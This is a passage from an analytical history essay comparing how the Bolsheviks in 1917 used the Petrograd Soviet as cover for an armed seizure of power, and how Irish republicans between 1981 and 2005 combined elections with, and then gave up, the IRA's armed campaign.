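Hitler therefore had to keep several hundred thousand men ready for a revolution while ordering them to obey the law and threatening to expel those who didn't. Many of them wanted the revolution. The Berlin SA revolted against the party's leadership in 1930 and again in 1931. In 1934, after securing power, Hitler had Röhm and other SA commanders killed.

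## A lawful body as cover for armed seizure: the Bolsheviks in 1917

The Bolsheviks, the radical wing of Russian Marxism under Vladimir Lenin, came to power by using their position in a lawful body, the Petrograd Soviet, to protect preparations for an armed seizure. This was roughly the reverse of what the Nazis did later, when they used a militia to get better terms for lawful office. The Soviet was a council of deputies elected by the capital's workers and soldiers, and the soldiers trusted it far more than they trusted any party.

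There was little secrecy in Petrograd about the coming insurrection. Newspapers discussed it for weeks, and a Bolshevik leader told the Soviet openly that his party was preparing to take power. Acting through a lawful body helped the Bolsheviks mainly because it gave soldiers who would not have risen for the party a reason to disobey the government.

The dates below follow the Russian calendar of the time, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one. The October Revolution therefore falls on 25 October rather than 7 November.

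### Two authorities in one capital

In February 1917 workers and mutinous soldiers brought down the tsar, and two bodies took over his authority. The Provisional Government, at first mostly liberals, was to rule until the country elected a Constituent Assembly to design a permanent political system. The other body was the Petrograd Soviet, and more soviets soon formed across the country.

Lenin (1917) gave this situation its usual name in *The Dual Power*. He wrote in April that a second government, still weak but real and growing, had arisen alongside the official one, and that its power came from the direct action of the people rather than from any law. He thought nobody could have foreseen it. Leon Trotsky, who joined the Bolsheviks that summer, later argued in *Dual Power* that such divided authority was a condition of social crisis and not peculiar to Russia. The Bolsheviks did not invent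 it, and neither man thought they had. The Mensheviks, a more moderate Marxist party, convened the Petrograd Soviet, as Jacobin's *From Compromise to Power* describes, and led it until September with the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), the main peasant party. Swain (2017), in *The Centenary of the Russian Revolution*, attributes their early lead to chance. When the First World War began, the tsar's government had arrested the Bolshevik deputies in parliament, a group that the police agent Roman Malinovsky had led until 1914, but left the Menshevik deputies free.

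The Soviet, under its moderate leaders, was also the first to loosen the government's hold on the army. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch describes this in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*. Under pressure from the Soviet, the government promised not to disarm the troops who had joined the revolution or remove them from the capital. The Soviet's Order Number One told soldiers to elect committees, gave those committees control of all weapons, and told soldiers to follow the government's military orders only where these did not conflict with the Soviet's. In April some regiments joined a protest and ignored their general's order to return to barracks, but went back when the Soviet told them to.

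No statute had created the soviets, but they counted as lawful because the government tolerated them, bargained with them and took moderate socialists into the cabinet from the spring.

Lenin concluded that the Provisional Government ought to fall but could not yet, because the Soviet supported it. The party would first have to win a majority. He wrote that there was no other road to power as long as nobody used violence against the people.

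### Soviets, regiments and factory guards

The Bolsheviks lawfully contested elections to the soviets, the factory committees and the city councils, and published legal newspapers. They began as a small minority, with 105 places at the first national Congress of Soviets in June, against 248 for the Mensheviks and 285 for the Socialist Revolutionaries, according to Walford's *Not Even by Force*.

The armed track consisted of the Red Guard and the Petrograd garrison. The Red Guard was made up of factory workers and still had only a few thousand rifles in August. The garrison had some 215,000 to 300,000 men in February. Most were poorly trained wartime recruits, and many wanted above all to avoid the front. The leaders of the Bolshevik Military Organization thought it nearly self-evident that controlling the garrison meant controlling Petrograd. Other parties also set up military branches, but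 only the Bolshevik one was really active among these troops. It formed cells down to company level, opened a soldiers' club and published a newspaper, *Soldatskaia pravda*, which reached a circulation of 50,000.

Undermining an army from within is normally covert work, but in Petrograd the Bolsheviks could do most of it openly because soldiers now had full civil rights when off duty. The garrison campaign therefore grew out of the party's lawful activity and aided its armed effort, and it is hard to say where one ended and the other began.

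The party's Central Committee was supposed to direct both the lawful and the armed efforts, but its authority was limited. Rabinowitch (2010) compared the Central Committee's newspaper with *Soldatskaia pravda*, the Military Organization's paper, and found that before July the Central Committee grew cautious while the Military Organization grew more militant.

### The July Days

In June the government launched an offensive against the Germans and Austrians and ordered regiments in Petrograd to send men and weapons to the front. Lenin spent the second half of the month urging patience, because he expected the provinces and the army to oppose an uprising in the capital. On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment took to the streets anyway, with the help of Military Organization members in its ranks. Other regiments, sailors from the Kronstadt naval base and many factory workers followed. They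 wanted to overthrow the Provisional Government and make the Soviet take its place. The Central Committee agreed to lead the movement only after the party's military and city organisations had already joined it.

The Soviet's leaders refused the power the crowd offered them. The demonstrators wanted "all power to the soviets", so they could hardly overthrow the Soviet for refusing, and the movement lost its direction. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Trotsky points out that the marchers passed the most important government buildings without occupying them. He quotes Lenin's description of the event as "considerably more than a demonstration and less than a revolution". A commission of inquiry counted 29 dead and 114 wounded.

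Trotsky also insists that the party had no plan for an insurrection. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Rabinowitch, who had no such interest, agrees that the rising broke out against the wishes of most of the Central Committee. But Rabinowitch also finds evidence that the leaders of the Military Organization had begun to plan a rising of their own on 22 June, partly because they feared losing their followers to the anarchists.

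On 4 July the government had almost no troops in the city willing to defend it. Then news came that loyal units were on their way from the front, and officials released documents purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral turned against the Bolsheviks. The government arrested many of the party's leaders and banned *Soldatskaia pravda*. Lenin went into hiding for 111 days, by the count in Trotsky's *History*. On 11 July the new prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, approved a plan that sorted regiments by how far they had taken part. It would have disbanded the worst offenders for good and cut the garrison by 100,000 men.

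This was a clear case of exposure. Some of those on the armed track acted without permission, and the whole party was punished, including leaders who had tried to stop them.

### Why the party survived

The government only partly carried out its threats. Field commanders did not want mutinous soldiers as replacements, so many of the transfers never happened. Investigators collected persuasive evidence of the Bolsheviks' role, but the government did not publish it and brought none of the arrested men to trial. The top leaders of the Military Organization escaped arrest, and their newspaper soon reappeared under another title.

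The party had lost many of its leaders and much of its press, but the soviets also stayed open, and Bolshevik deputies went on working in them. The government could scarcely have closed the soviets, since it had survived July largely on the Soviet's authority. When loyal troops reached the Soviet's building on 5 July, their commander placed them under its executive committee and, according to Trotsky, did not mention the government.

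After July, Lenin no longer believed that soviets under moderate leadership could become revolutionary. He wanted the party to drop the slogan "All Power to the Soviets", shift its work to the factory committees and prepare its own armed uprising. Party leaders in Petrograd resisted because they knew how attached workers and soldiers were to their soviets. A party congress in August withdrew the slogan but confirmed that work in the soviets remained central. Rabinowitch regards the decision to stay in the soviets as one of those that made the October seizure of power possible. This seems right, since the party could not have used the Soviet's authority in October if it had abandoned the soviets in July.

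In late August the army's commander-in-chief, General Lavr Kornilov, tried to establish a military dictatorship. He had been negotiating with Kerensky, and how far Kerensky was involved is still unclear. To stop Kornilov, the government and the Soviet released imprisoned Bolsheviks and let the party's supporters have weapons. Bolsheviks in the Soviet's leadership helped to organise the resistance, and the attempt collapsed. Kornilov's attempt seemed to many soldiers to prove what the party had been saying about counter-revolution. It also destroyed what remained of the officers' authority and of the troops' loyalty to Kerensky.

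The party's recovery was only partly due to Kornilov. Rabinowitch thinks the Bolsheviks had already regained much of their ground in the garrison by late August, because the offensive had failed and they were the only major party that had not supported the war. Swain adds that workers turned to them over the summer as owners tried to close factories. Kornilov's failure was probably the main reason the recovery grew into majorities. Within weeks the Bolsheviks controlled the soviets of Petrograd and Moscow. The revolutionary writer Victor Serge records that Trotsky became president of the Petrograd Soviet on 25 September, and by his figures the party took just over half the vote in Moscow's municipal elections.

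### A majority as a reason for insurrection

In April Lenin had treated winning a majority as the alternative to a minority seizing power, but in September he treated it as the signal for an insurrection. In his letter of 12 September, *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power*, translated as *Lenin Calls for Insurrection* (1917), he argued that the party "can and must" take power because it now led the soviets of both capitals. In a second letter two days later, he told the party to surround the theatre where a conference of socialist parties was meeting, seize the telephone exchange, and arrest the general staff and the government.

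The Central Committee considered burning the letters, but voted to keep one copy of each and to prevent any movement into the streets. Meanwhile the party continued to take part in the conference that Lenin wanted it to surround. Rabinowitch has reconsidered many times whether a September rising could have worked, and has always concluded that it would have ended in a worse defeat than the one in July. According to Stalin, Lenin later admitted that he had been wrong.

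Lenin returned to the city and pressed his case in person. On 10 October the Central Committee voted 10 to 2 to put armed uprising on the agenda, but the resolution set no date. *Central Committee Decides on Armed Uprising*, in the document collection Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reports that Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev voted against and warned of disaster, while Lenin argued that delay would lose the opportunity.

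On 15 and 16 October the party asked its local organisers whether anybody would fight. Of nineteen district representatives, eight said that people were ready to act, about six could not tell, and five said that people did not want to. V. I. Nevskii of the Military Organization, whose members had gone to prison after July, said that technical preparations had not begun. Another organiser reported that people in his district would come out against the government if the Soviet asked them to, but that few would if the party asked.

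That difference explains much of what followed. The party had many sympathisers but could not order them into battle. The Soviet could perhaps do so, as long as its call looked like self-defence.

### The Military Revolutionary Committee

Kerensky's government gave the Bolsheviks their occasion in early October, when it ordered much of the garrison to prepare for transfer to the front, saying that the Germans threatened Petrograd. The soldiers suspected a second Kornilov plot to strip the capital of revolutionary troops. They were at least right that the army had not asked for them. On 17 October the commander of the northern front reminded the war minister, in a secret telegram that Trotsky prints, that sending the garrison had been the ministry's idea, not his.

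The Mensheviks tried to calm the dispute by proposing a committee of the Soviet to look into the city's defence and win the workers' cooperation. To their surprise, the Bolsheviks agreed. The party's Military Organization had already been drawing up plans for a headquarters to lead a rising, but had not worked out how to fit one inside an elected council where its opponents also sat. The Menshevik proposal gave it a way to do so, and the new body became the Military Revolutionary Committee.

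The committee's stated purpose was defensive. It would count troops and ammunition, keep discipline, protect Petrograd from the Germans and protect the coming second Congress of Soviets from counter-revolution. Its first chairman, Lazimir, was a young Left SR, from the wing of the SRs that was moving towards the Bolsheviks. Trotsky says the Bolsheviks chose him as camouflage. He also says that when he edited Lazimir's draft rules, he made the practical plans for winning over the garrison more precise and the revolutionary goal vaguer.

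The Mensheviks complained that the Bolsheviks had turned a patriotic Menshevik proposal into a screen for insurrection, and they had their objection entered in the record. The soldiers' section of the Soviet approved the committee's rules by 283 votes to one, with 23 abstentions. Trotsky wrote that everybody understood the camouflage but nobody could break through it. The moderates had themselves used the Soviet to overrule the government's orders to troops, so they could not easily argue against the new majority doing the same.

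The defensive purpose was partly real. Many soldiers feared a counter-revolution, and a Soviet that took power would have had to defend the city. On 18 October the committee's supporters asked regimental delegates where they stood. Most of the important units said they would come out if the Petrograd Soviet told them to, but the grenadiers said they would do so only for the Congress of Soviets.

### The disclosure of the plan

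Kamenev and Zinoviev rejected the decision of 10 October and circulated a memorandum against it. On 18 October Kamenev came close to publishing the plan in *Novaia zhizn*, the newspaper of the writer Maxim Gorky. Lenin was furious, and for a while he seems to have thought the chance had gone. He then attacked the two men in the party's newspaper. *Lenin's Reply to Zinoviev and Kamenev* (1917), which ran over three issues, quoted their argument that an uprising without a majority among the people was hopeless, so anyone who bought the paper could now read a debate about whether to overthrow the government.

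This would have been fatal to most conspiracies, but it changed little here, partly because the government had expected a rising for weeks and learned neither a date nor a plan. Officials had already reinforced the Winter Palace, where the cabinet met, because of a newspaper story that was probably a forgery. They did not know that they lacked soldiers they could rely on. Around this time the commander of the Petrograd district was still reporting that the garrison as a whole supported the government.

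The Soviet also gave Trotsky a way to deny the plan without quite lying. On the evening of 18 October he told its members that the Soviet was an elected body, that it published its decisions, and that "no armed actions have been settled upon by us". This was true of the Soviet, though the party's Central Committee had settled on armed action eight days earlier. He added that workers and soldiers would come out to the last man if the Soviet had to call them, and admitted that he had signed an order to a state factory for 5,000 rifles. Two days earlier, when a Menshevik accused the Bolsheviks of preparing to seize power, he had answered that they made no secret of it.

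The split in the party may even have helped the Bolsheviks. Kerensky later recalled that on the night of the rising, the Menshevik leader Fyodor Dan told him he was exaggerating the danger, because the Bolsheviks had promised to submit to the majority in the Soviet and disband their military staff the next day. Kerensky thought the party had sent skilled deceivers to these talks. According to Trotsky, the negotiators were Bolsheviks who sincerely wanted to call off the insurrection, which would have made them convincing.

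### Lenin, Trotsky and the Congress

Lenin and Trotsky both wanted to seize power, but they disagreed about when to act and in whose name. Lenin wanted the party to take power first and let the Congress of Soviets approve it afterwards. He called waiting for the Congress a childish game of formalities, and feared that in the meantime the government would surrender Petrograd to the Germans or the party's supporters would lose heart.

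In *The Lessons of October*, Trotsky defends the other course, which he and most of the Petrograd leaders followed. They prepared the rising through the Soviet and presented every step as defence of the Congress, which was due to open on 20 October and was then postponed to the 25th. "Waging an offensive all along the line," he writes, "we kept up the appearance of being on the defensive." In his view, this won over soldiers who would not have followed the party alone. It also meant that the government could not defend itself in earnest without banning the Congress, which would have given the Bolsheviks an excellent reason to rise.

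Events went largely as Trotsky wished until the last night. From 20 October the Military Revolutionary Committee sent its own commissars to regiments and arms depots in place of the government's. On the 21st it demanded the right to approve all orders to the troops. The district commander refused. Nearly the whole garrison then agreed to treat orders without the committee's signature as invalid, so the government lost its army in the capital without any fighting.

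Early on 24 October Kerensky struck back feebly by closing two Bolshevik newspapers. The committee reopened them by force and began to occupy bridges, stations and the telephone exchange, all in the name of defence. That evening, in a *Letter To Central Committee Members* first published in 1924, Lenin demanded that the party arrest the government the same night. He wrote that waiting for "the wavering vote" of the Congress would be a disaster or a mere formality. He no longer cared whether the Military Revolutionary Committee or "some other institution" formally took power. *Lenin Urges the Immediate Seizure of Power*, another edition of the letter, warns in its introduction that the text may show a man trying to force a decision from hiding rather than one in command of the rising. Lenin arrived at headquarters before dawn, and according to Rabinowitch the open attack began only then. By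 the following night the Bolsheviks had taken the Winter Palace and arrested the ministers.

Trotsky claimed that the outcome was three-quarters settled, if not nine-tenths, before 25 October. Critics mocked the claim because it could be read as dating the victory to 9 October, before the party had voted for a rising. In an appendix to his *History*, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces, he accepted that nothing could have been nine-tenths done that day, when the Soviet had only just taken up the question of the transfer. The claim is much stronger for 23 October, when the committee controlled the garrison, and Rabinowitch largely supports it for that date.

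In Moscow, the Bolsheviks also had a majority in the soviet, but no dispute over moving the troops had prepared the garrison, and the fighting was much longer and bloodier than in Petrograd. Trotsky attributes the difference mainly to this lack of preparation, but he also blames indecisive leaders, so comparing the two cities can't isolate the effect of the legal cover. He did not recommend the method to others. It had depended on a huge peasant army that no longer wanted to fight, and he was certain that it would never be repeated in the same form.

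If the defensive strategy had nearly won already, Lenin's hurry needs another explanation. Rabinowitch argues that Lenin wanted to prevent the Congress from forming a coalition. Most of the arriving delegates favoured a government of all the socialist parties, which would have given the moderates a real voice. Acting in the Soviet's name had brought the Bolsheviks support, but it also implied that they would share power with the other parties in the Soviet. The attack broke that implied bargain, and the chance of cooperation disappeared. Even the Left SRs felt betrayed and at first refused to join the new government, so Lenin formed a cabinet of Bolsheviks alone.

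### Coup or popular revolution

The Harvard historian Richard Pipes called October the "capture of governmental power by a small minority" (quoted by the historian Sean McMeekin in Time, 2017). According to the Publishers Weekly review of his *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution*, Pipes argues that it was a conspiracy that put on a show of mass participation with almost no mass involvement. Much of the evidence above fits this view, since a small group made the decision in secret, few people fought, and the organisers' own reports described widespread apathy.

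Rabinowitch grew up among Russian émigrés who held the same view, and changed his mind when he read the sources. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) he concluded that the party's goals, "as the masses understood them", had strong popular support. People wanted peace, land, bread and a government of the soviets. He found that the party stayed open and argumentative, which kept it in touch with what workers and soldiers would accept. He had expected to find that it recovered from its setback in July by becoming more disciplined and centralised. He still holds this view in the preface to his latest book (University of Pittsburgh Press, 2026).

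The small number of fighters does not settle the question, since hardly anybody fought for the government either. The phrase "as the masses understood them" matters in Rabinowitch's conclusion because most soldiers supported power for the soviets, which they took to mean several socialist parties together, not rule by the Bolsheviks alone. Swain accordingly sees both a social revolution and a coup, with the coup aimed less at Kerensky than at the Left SRs, who by then were beginning to speak for most peasants. On this reading, the cover misled the party's allies more than its enemies, because the Mensheviks knew an insurrection was coming, while many of the soldiers and Left SRs who helped did not know what sort of government they were helping to install.

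### The election the party lost

The one lawful contest left was the election to the Constituent Assembly. The Bolsheviks had campaigned for the soviets to hold power only until that assembly could meet, and they let the election go ahead in November. Surviving returns are incomplete, but on the usual figures the SRs won about 38 per cent of the vote and the Bolsheviks 23 per cent, with the Bolsheviks taking 183 of the 767 seats.

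In his *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* (1917), Lenin granted that the demand for an assembly had been perfectly legitimate in a bourgeois republic. *Constituent Assembly*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, sets out his two reasons for not being bound by the result. He argued that the ballot had not separated the Left SRs, who supported the October Revolution, from the SRs who opposed it, and that the soviets were a higher form of democracy. The first complaint was fair, because voters who favoured the Left SRs often had no way to vote for them separately. But it was a reason to hold a new election, and it did not give the Bolsheviks a majority when they had won 23 per cent of the vote. The second argument would have justified ignoring any election result.

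The Assembly met on 5 January 1918 and refused to recognise the authority of the soviets. The Bolshevik delegates walked out, according to *Proletarian Rule vs. Constituent Assembly* (2017), an article in the Trotskyist newspaper Workers Vanguard that defends the government's decision to dissolve the Assembly the next day. A draft of the dissolution decree, in the Marxists Internet Archive (1918), says that what remained of the Assembly could serve only as a "screen" for counter-revolutionaries who wanted to overthrow Soviet power. Ten weeks earlier, the Bolsheviks had used an elected body as cover for their own seizure of power.

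The soviets soon lost their independence too. The Left SRs had eventually joined the government in what Swain calls an on-off coalition, which ended in July 1918 after Lenin gerrymandered the elections to the Fifth Congress of Soviets.

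## When elections displace the armed campaign: Irish republicans, 1981–2005

Unlike the Nazis and the Bolsheviks, who kept their armed men until they controlled the state, the Irish republican movement gave up its weapons without achieving its main aim, a united Ireland. In 1981 it added elections to a guerrilla campaign that had already lasted more than ten years, and by 2005 it had ended the campaign but continued to contest elections.

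Republican leaders had promised their followers that votes would strengthen the armed campaign. Electoral support gave the movement a better claim to a place in negotiations, but the movement risked losing that support each time an IRA bomb killed civilians.

### A party that refused its seats

The partition of 1921 left six north-eastern counties in the United Kingdom as Northern Ireland. Protestant unionists, who wanted to stay British, outnumbered Catholic nationalists there, most of whom wanted a united Ireland. The other twenty-six counties became independent and now form the Republic of Ireland. Republicans, the nationalists who accepted the use of force, regarded both states as illegitimate. Their party, Sinn Féin, sometimes contested elections but refused on principle to take any seat it won, a policy called abstentionism. The political scientist Henry Patterson wrote in *Gerry Adams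 and the Modernisation of Republicanism* (1990) that this policy had kept republicans on the margins of southern politics since 1923.

The Provisional IRA and its party came out of a split in 1969 and 1970, caused partly by the existing leaders' wish to reconsider abstentionism. Those leaders' followers, the Officials, later gave up violence and became the Workers' Party. The Provisionals' party was at first the junior partner. Its secretary said in 1975 that the party supported all actions by the IRA's Army Council, the seven-member body that led the campaign. The armed side thus gave the movement the common direction that a multi-track strategy requires.

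The IRA's violence brought British officials to talks in 1972 and 1975, but both rounds failed. Thomas Leahy (2025), in *Tactical use of armed struggle*, attributes this partly to the ceasefires, because the IRA had no other leverage over the government once it stopped shooting. Unlike the unionist parties, the Irish government and the moderate nationalists of the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), republicans had no election results to show that they had public support. The British government had helped keep them out of elections by banning Sinn Féin until 1974.

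The truce of 1975 demoralised the IRA and discredited its mostly southern leaders. A younger northern group around Gerry Adams, a Belfast republican, replaced them. In 1977 the new leaders had a veteran read out their warning at the movement's annual commemoration that republicans had isolated themselves around the armed struggle and needed the support of workers in the Republic. The IRA now spoke of a "long war" that might take decades, but the movement did not yet have a plan to stand for office.

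### The hunger strike and Morrison's question

The British government had meanwhile begun to treat newly convicted IRA prisoners as ordinary criminals. The prisoners protested for years and went on hunger strike in 1980 and again in 1981, when Bobby Sands led them. During his strike, Sands stood as an abstentionist in a by-election for the Westminster seat of Fermanagh and South Tyrone and won. He died in May, and nine more prisoners died after him. Two other republican prisoners won seats in the Irish parliament that summer.

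People could vote for Sands to save his life, or to protest against the government's treatment of prisoners, without approving of the IRA's bombs. The movement's electoral breakthrough came from the suffering of its own members, so it is poor evidence that killing other people wins votes.

Many in the IRA still feared that standing in elections would make British rule look legitimate. At Sinn Féin's conference later that year, Danny Morrison, its publicity director, tried to reassure them. "Who here really believes we can win the war through the ballot box?" he asked. He then asked whether anyone would object if republicans took power in Ireland "with a ballot paper in this hand and an Armalite in this hand". The Armalite was the IRA's best-known rifle. The speech gave the strategy its name, but Morrison did not explain how elections and the armed campaign would work together.

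Sinn Féin took about 10 per cent of the Northern Ireland vote in an assembly election in 1982 and 13 per cent in the British general election of 1983, when Adams won West Belfast. For a while it seemed able to overtake the SDLP, but it never won more than about 40 per cent of Catholic voters in the 1980s. By Patterson's figures, it took 11.3 per cent in the local elections of both 1985 and 1989.

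Ian McAllister's *The Armalite and the ballot box* (2004) used surveys from four decades and found that Sinn Féin drew mainly on new voters and previous non-voters, not on other parties' supporters, at a time when Catholics made up a growing share of the young. The SDLP's vote did not fall. McAllister attributes the mobilisation partly to Adams's personal influence and partly to public support for the IRA's campaign, and concludes that the parallel strategy brought "major political dividends".

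The link between voting for Sinn Féin and supporting the IRA is the best evidence of reinforcement in the Irish case, since it suggests that some people voted for the party because of the armed campaign. It doesn't show that the party did better with the campaign than it would have without it. Sinn Féin had barely contested elections in the North before 1981, so some of its gains must have come from putting up candidates. McAllister also treats the strategy as continuing through the 1990s, when the IRA was on ceasefire for much of the time.

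The new voters were also a limited base. A third of them were unemployed, compared with 13 per cent of SDLP voters, and about half were under 34. To grow further, Sinn Féin needed to win over older and better-off Catholics, who were much less likely to forgive the violence.

Sinn Féin's early gains alarmed the British and Irish governments. In November 1985 they signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement, which gave Dublin a formal say in Northern Ireland's affairs. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had narrowly escaped an IRA bomb in Brighton a year earlier and had promised not to weaken. Patterson finds it hard to imagine Thatcher signing without the fear that Sinn Féin would destroy the SDLP. If so, republicans had obtained a real concession, but the governments designed it to help the republicans' rival, the SDLP, and it raised that party's morale.

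### The split of 1986

Adams had stalled in the North, so he turned to the Republic. His strategy had always depended on winning support there, and abstentionism seemed the obvious obstacle. In 1986 the party conference voted to let members take seats in the Dáil, the Irish parliament, after a special IRA convention had approved the change. Ruairí Ó Brádaigh and Dáithí Ó Conaill, who had led the movement in the 1970s, walked out with a minority of members and founded Republican Sinn Féin. An armed group, the Continuity IRA, also emerged from the split.

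Adams kept the split small by presenting the change as a way to help the armed campaign. He told the conference that the leaders of 1969 had been abandoning armed struggle when they proposed taking seats, whereas the present leaders supported the IRA. He also said that year that he would not remain a member of Sinn Féin if it ever disowned the armed struggle. Joe Cahill, a veteran who had denounced taking seats sixteen years earlier, predicted that the IRA would have forced the British to the conference table by the election after next.

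Krings (2006) reports in *‘With a ballot paper in both hands’* that Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander in Derry, claimed a presence in the Dáil would protect the IRA from repression by Dublin. It would have given the IRA cover, much as the Petrograd Soviet had for the Bolsheviks. But Sinn Féin won no seats, and its share of the vote in the Republic was 1.8 per cent in 1987 and 1.2 per cent in 1989.

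The Workers' Party, descended from the other side of the 1969–70 split, won seven Dáil seats in 1989. It had given up violence, but it had also dropped much of its nationalism and campaigned on southern workers' own grievances, so comparing it with Sinn Féin can't isolate the effect of violence on electoral support. Adams blamed Sinn Féin's 1987 result on timing and on a broadcasting law that kept the party off radio and television.

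### What the bombs cost

On 8 November 1987 the IRA bombed a Remembrance Day ceremony in Enniskillen and killed eleven people. It was the best known of a series of attacks that republicans called "mistakes". Others killed a baby and two Australian tourists in continental Europe. Adams criticised the IRA in public more and more often.

Sinn Féin lost 16 of its 59 council seats in the 1989 local elections, which Malgrem, in *Desynchronized Irish Republican Political Strategy*, attributes to the strain the IRA was putting on the party. Yet by Patterson's figures, its overall share of the vote had not changed since 1985. The party gained in Belfast but lost about 5 per cent in rural areas, partly because of the civilian deaths. The overall share therefore did not reflect the seats lost outside the strongholds where people were most willing to excuse the IRA.

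The armed campaign also made it harder for Sinn Féin to represent people in its strongholds. In March 1990 the party held an internal conference on the damage done by civilian deaths and by the bombing of "economic targets". Its politicians were asking for jobs and investment in West Belfast while the IRA was driving employers away. From October 1988 the British government banned broadcast interviews with the party. Richard McAuley, Sinn Féin's press officer, admitted that the party would not "realise our full potential as long as the war is going on".

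By then the party was also drawing people away from the IRA. One journalist who followed the movement closely wrote in 1989 that Sinn Féin had attracted most of the movement's best talent since 1982. Elections had begun to displace the armed campaign among activists long before any leader proposed a ceasefire.

IRA prisoners brought Sinn Féin its first large vote, so Malgrem's claim that the electoral and armed sides of the strategy each grew only at the other's expense is too strong for the early years. In *Irish Republican Politics and Violence before the Peace Process, 1968–1994*, Mulholland describes how armed struggle became a "declining asset" as it came to look less like popular guerrilla warfare and more like terrorism. In 1992 Sinn Féin's share of the Northern Ireland vote fell to 10 per cent, and Adams lost his seat in West Belfast.

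### From ceasefire to settlement

Republicans could escape this isolation by allying with other nationalists, but their potential allies wanted a ceasefire first. Talks with the SDLP in 1988 failed because Sinn Féin would not consider a ceasefire. Adams and the SDLP's leader, John Hume, later resumed the talks, which became public in 1993. Krings points out that no Irish government could openly work with Sinn Féin while the IRA was killing people. The Irish prime minister, Albert Reynolds, threatened to go on without republicans if the IRA refused to stop.

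In December 1993 the British and Irish governments issued the Downing Street Declaration. Britain accepted that the people of Ireland alone should decide whether to unite, but insisted that a majority in Northern Ireland must agree, which left unionists able to refuse. A Sinn Féin conference rejected the declaration in July 1994, but the IRA still called a ceasefire a month later. By then Dublin had already rewarded republicans by lifting its broadcasting ban, and the United States had done so by giving Adams a visa.

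The British government then demanded that the IRA begin to disarm before Sinn Féin could join talks. The prime minister, John Major, had a shrinking majority and sometimes needed unionist votes in Parliament. On 9 February 1996 the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands. Tony Blair's Labour Party won a large majority in May 1997 and offered Sinn Féin a place in the talks in return for a new ceasefire and a pledge of non-violence. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July.

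The Docklands bomb may have helped, since it showed that the IRA would not disarm first, and it did not have to. But the offer came fifteen months later, after the May 1997 election had produced a government that did not depend on unionist votes. Sinn Féin won 16 per cent in Northern Ireland in that election, far more than in 1992, although the IRA had gone back to bombing. This suggests that violence did not put a simple ceiling on the party's support. However, the renewed campaign was much smaller than the old one, and the party now presented itself as a partner in making peace.

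The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to leave. Unionists and nationalists would share power in a regional government, with a council linking it to Dublin. The agreement also provided for police reform and for the release of paramilitary prisoners within two years. Sinn Féin gave up its refusal to sit in a Northern Ireland assembly.

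These compromises split the movement again. In 1997 a minority had left the IRA and formed the Real IRA, which kept fighting and killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998. Bernadette Sands McKevitt, a sister of Bobby Sands, rejected the settlement and said that "Bobby did not die for cross-border bodies with executive powers". Most members stayed with Adams both times. He had changed one principle at a time, giving up abstentionism in the Republic while the IRA was still fighting and calling ceasefires while it still had its weapons.

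### Weapons in reserve

The IRA kept those weapons for seven years after the agreement. Leahy argues that by then its leaders wanted them as insurance in case the British government and the unionists did not deliver police reform, working institutions and the removal of British troops. Other writers think republicans kept them to win further concessions. Leahy replies that republicans' main demands had hardly changed since 1994, and that they also had reason to fear another split.

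Blair later recalled the SDLP complaining that he would take them more seriously if they had weapons, which suggests that the IRA's weapons gave Sinn Féin leverage. But he added that the SDLP would never go into government with unionists unless Sinn Féin was there too, so Sinn Féin's votes and its place among nationalists would have counted even if the IRA had disarmed.

The weapons may have provided some insurance, but they also made it harder for the party to hold office. Unionists were reluctant to govern with a party whose private army still existed, and Britain suspended the new institutions four times between 1998 and 2007, the last time for nearly five years. The IRA began to destroy its weapons in October 2001, after the two governments had made new promises on policing and troops and the attacks of 11 September had increased American pressure.

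In December 2004 robbers stole more than £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. The police blamed the IRA, which denied it. In January 2005 a group that included IRA members killed Robert McCartney, a Catholic, after an argument in a Belfast bar. Neither crime had a military purpose, and both made the IRA look like a criminal organisation that Sinn Féin could not or would not control. At the time, the largest unionist party was demanding full disarmament as the price of sharing power.

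On 28 July 2005 the IRA ordered its members to dump arms and use only peaceful means. Two months later the international commission overseeing disarmament confirmed that the IRA had finished disarming. Leahy thinks the robbery and the murder hastened a decision that republicans were already going to make. That seems likely, given how much weaponry the IRA had destroyed since 2001, but it had stalled before, and nobody knows how long the decision would have taken without the scandals.

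### Why the campaign ended

Leahy mainly argues that republican leaders always used the IRA to get into negotiations and never expected it to win outright. Much of his evidence dates from the period itself. In July 1971 Ó Brádaigh said he could not imagine the IRA driving the British army into the sea, but that it might force the British to the conference table. A 1977 British intelligence report, which officials considered extremely important, said the leaders envisaged victory as a ceasefire followed by negotiations. On this reading, the campaign succeeded when Britain formally accepted Irish self-determination, and republicans then had no reason to continue it.

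This evidence shows that the leaders were calculating rather than fanatical, but it is less convincing about what they wanted from the talks. The same intelligence report lists the withdrawal of British troops and an independent Ulster among their demands. The historian Martyn Frampton, whose argument Leahy disputes, accepts that republicans always sought negotiations but says they expected these to produce a British declaration of intent to withdraw. They never got one. If the test of success is "self-determination in some form", almost any settlement that mentioned self-determination would pass.

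Nationalists had also been offered something similar in 1973, when the Sunningdale Agreement provided for power-sharing and a link with Dublin. The Provisionals rejected it, and about 2,000 people died between then and the 1998 agreement, which Seamus Mallon of the SDLP called "Sunningdale for slow learners". Leahy answers that no previous settlement had explicitly recognised a right of self-determination for the whole island. That difference is real but modest for so long a campaign, since unionists kept their power to refuse.

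Other scholars attribute the end of the armed campaign to military failure. Some think that informers and surveillance had put the IRA into decline, and others that neither side could beat the other. The second view better fits the IRA's ability to bomb London in 1996. But a stalemate doesn't force either side to stop, and in 1990 Patterson reported that weapons from Libya could keep the IRA going to the end of the decade. The IRA needed a reason to think that it would gain more by stopping than by continuing.

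For Krings, that reason was Sinn Féin, which gradually eclipsed the IRA as the main force in the movement. This is the most persuasive explanation, though the timing matters. In 1994 Sinn Féin had not grown in the North for ten years and had almost no support in the Republic. Its leaders were abandoning the armed campaign because they could see how many more votes and allies they might win without it, not because elections were already going well. After a decade of running a party, they wanted those votes and allies more than they once had. The stalemate also made the armed campaign less valuable to them, while the harm it did to the party was growing.

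### Growth after the ceasefires

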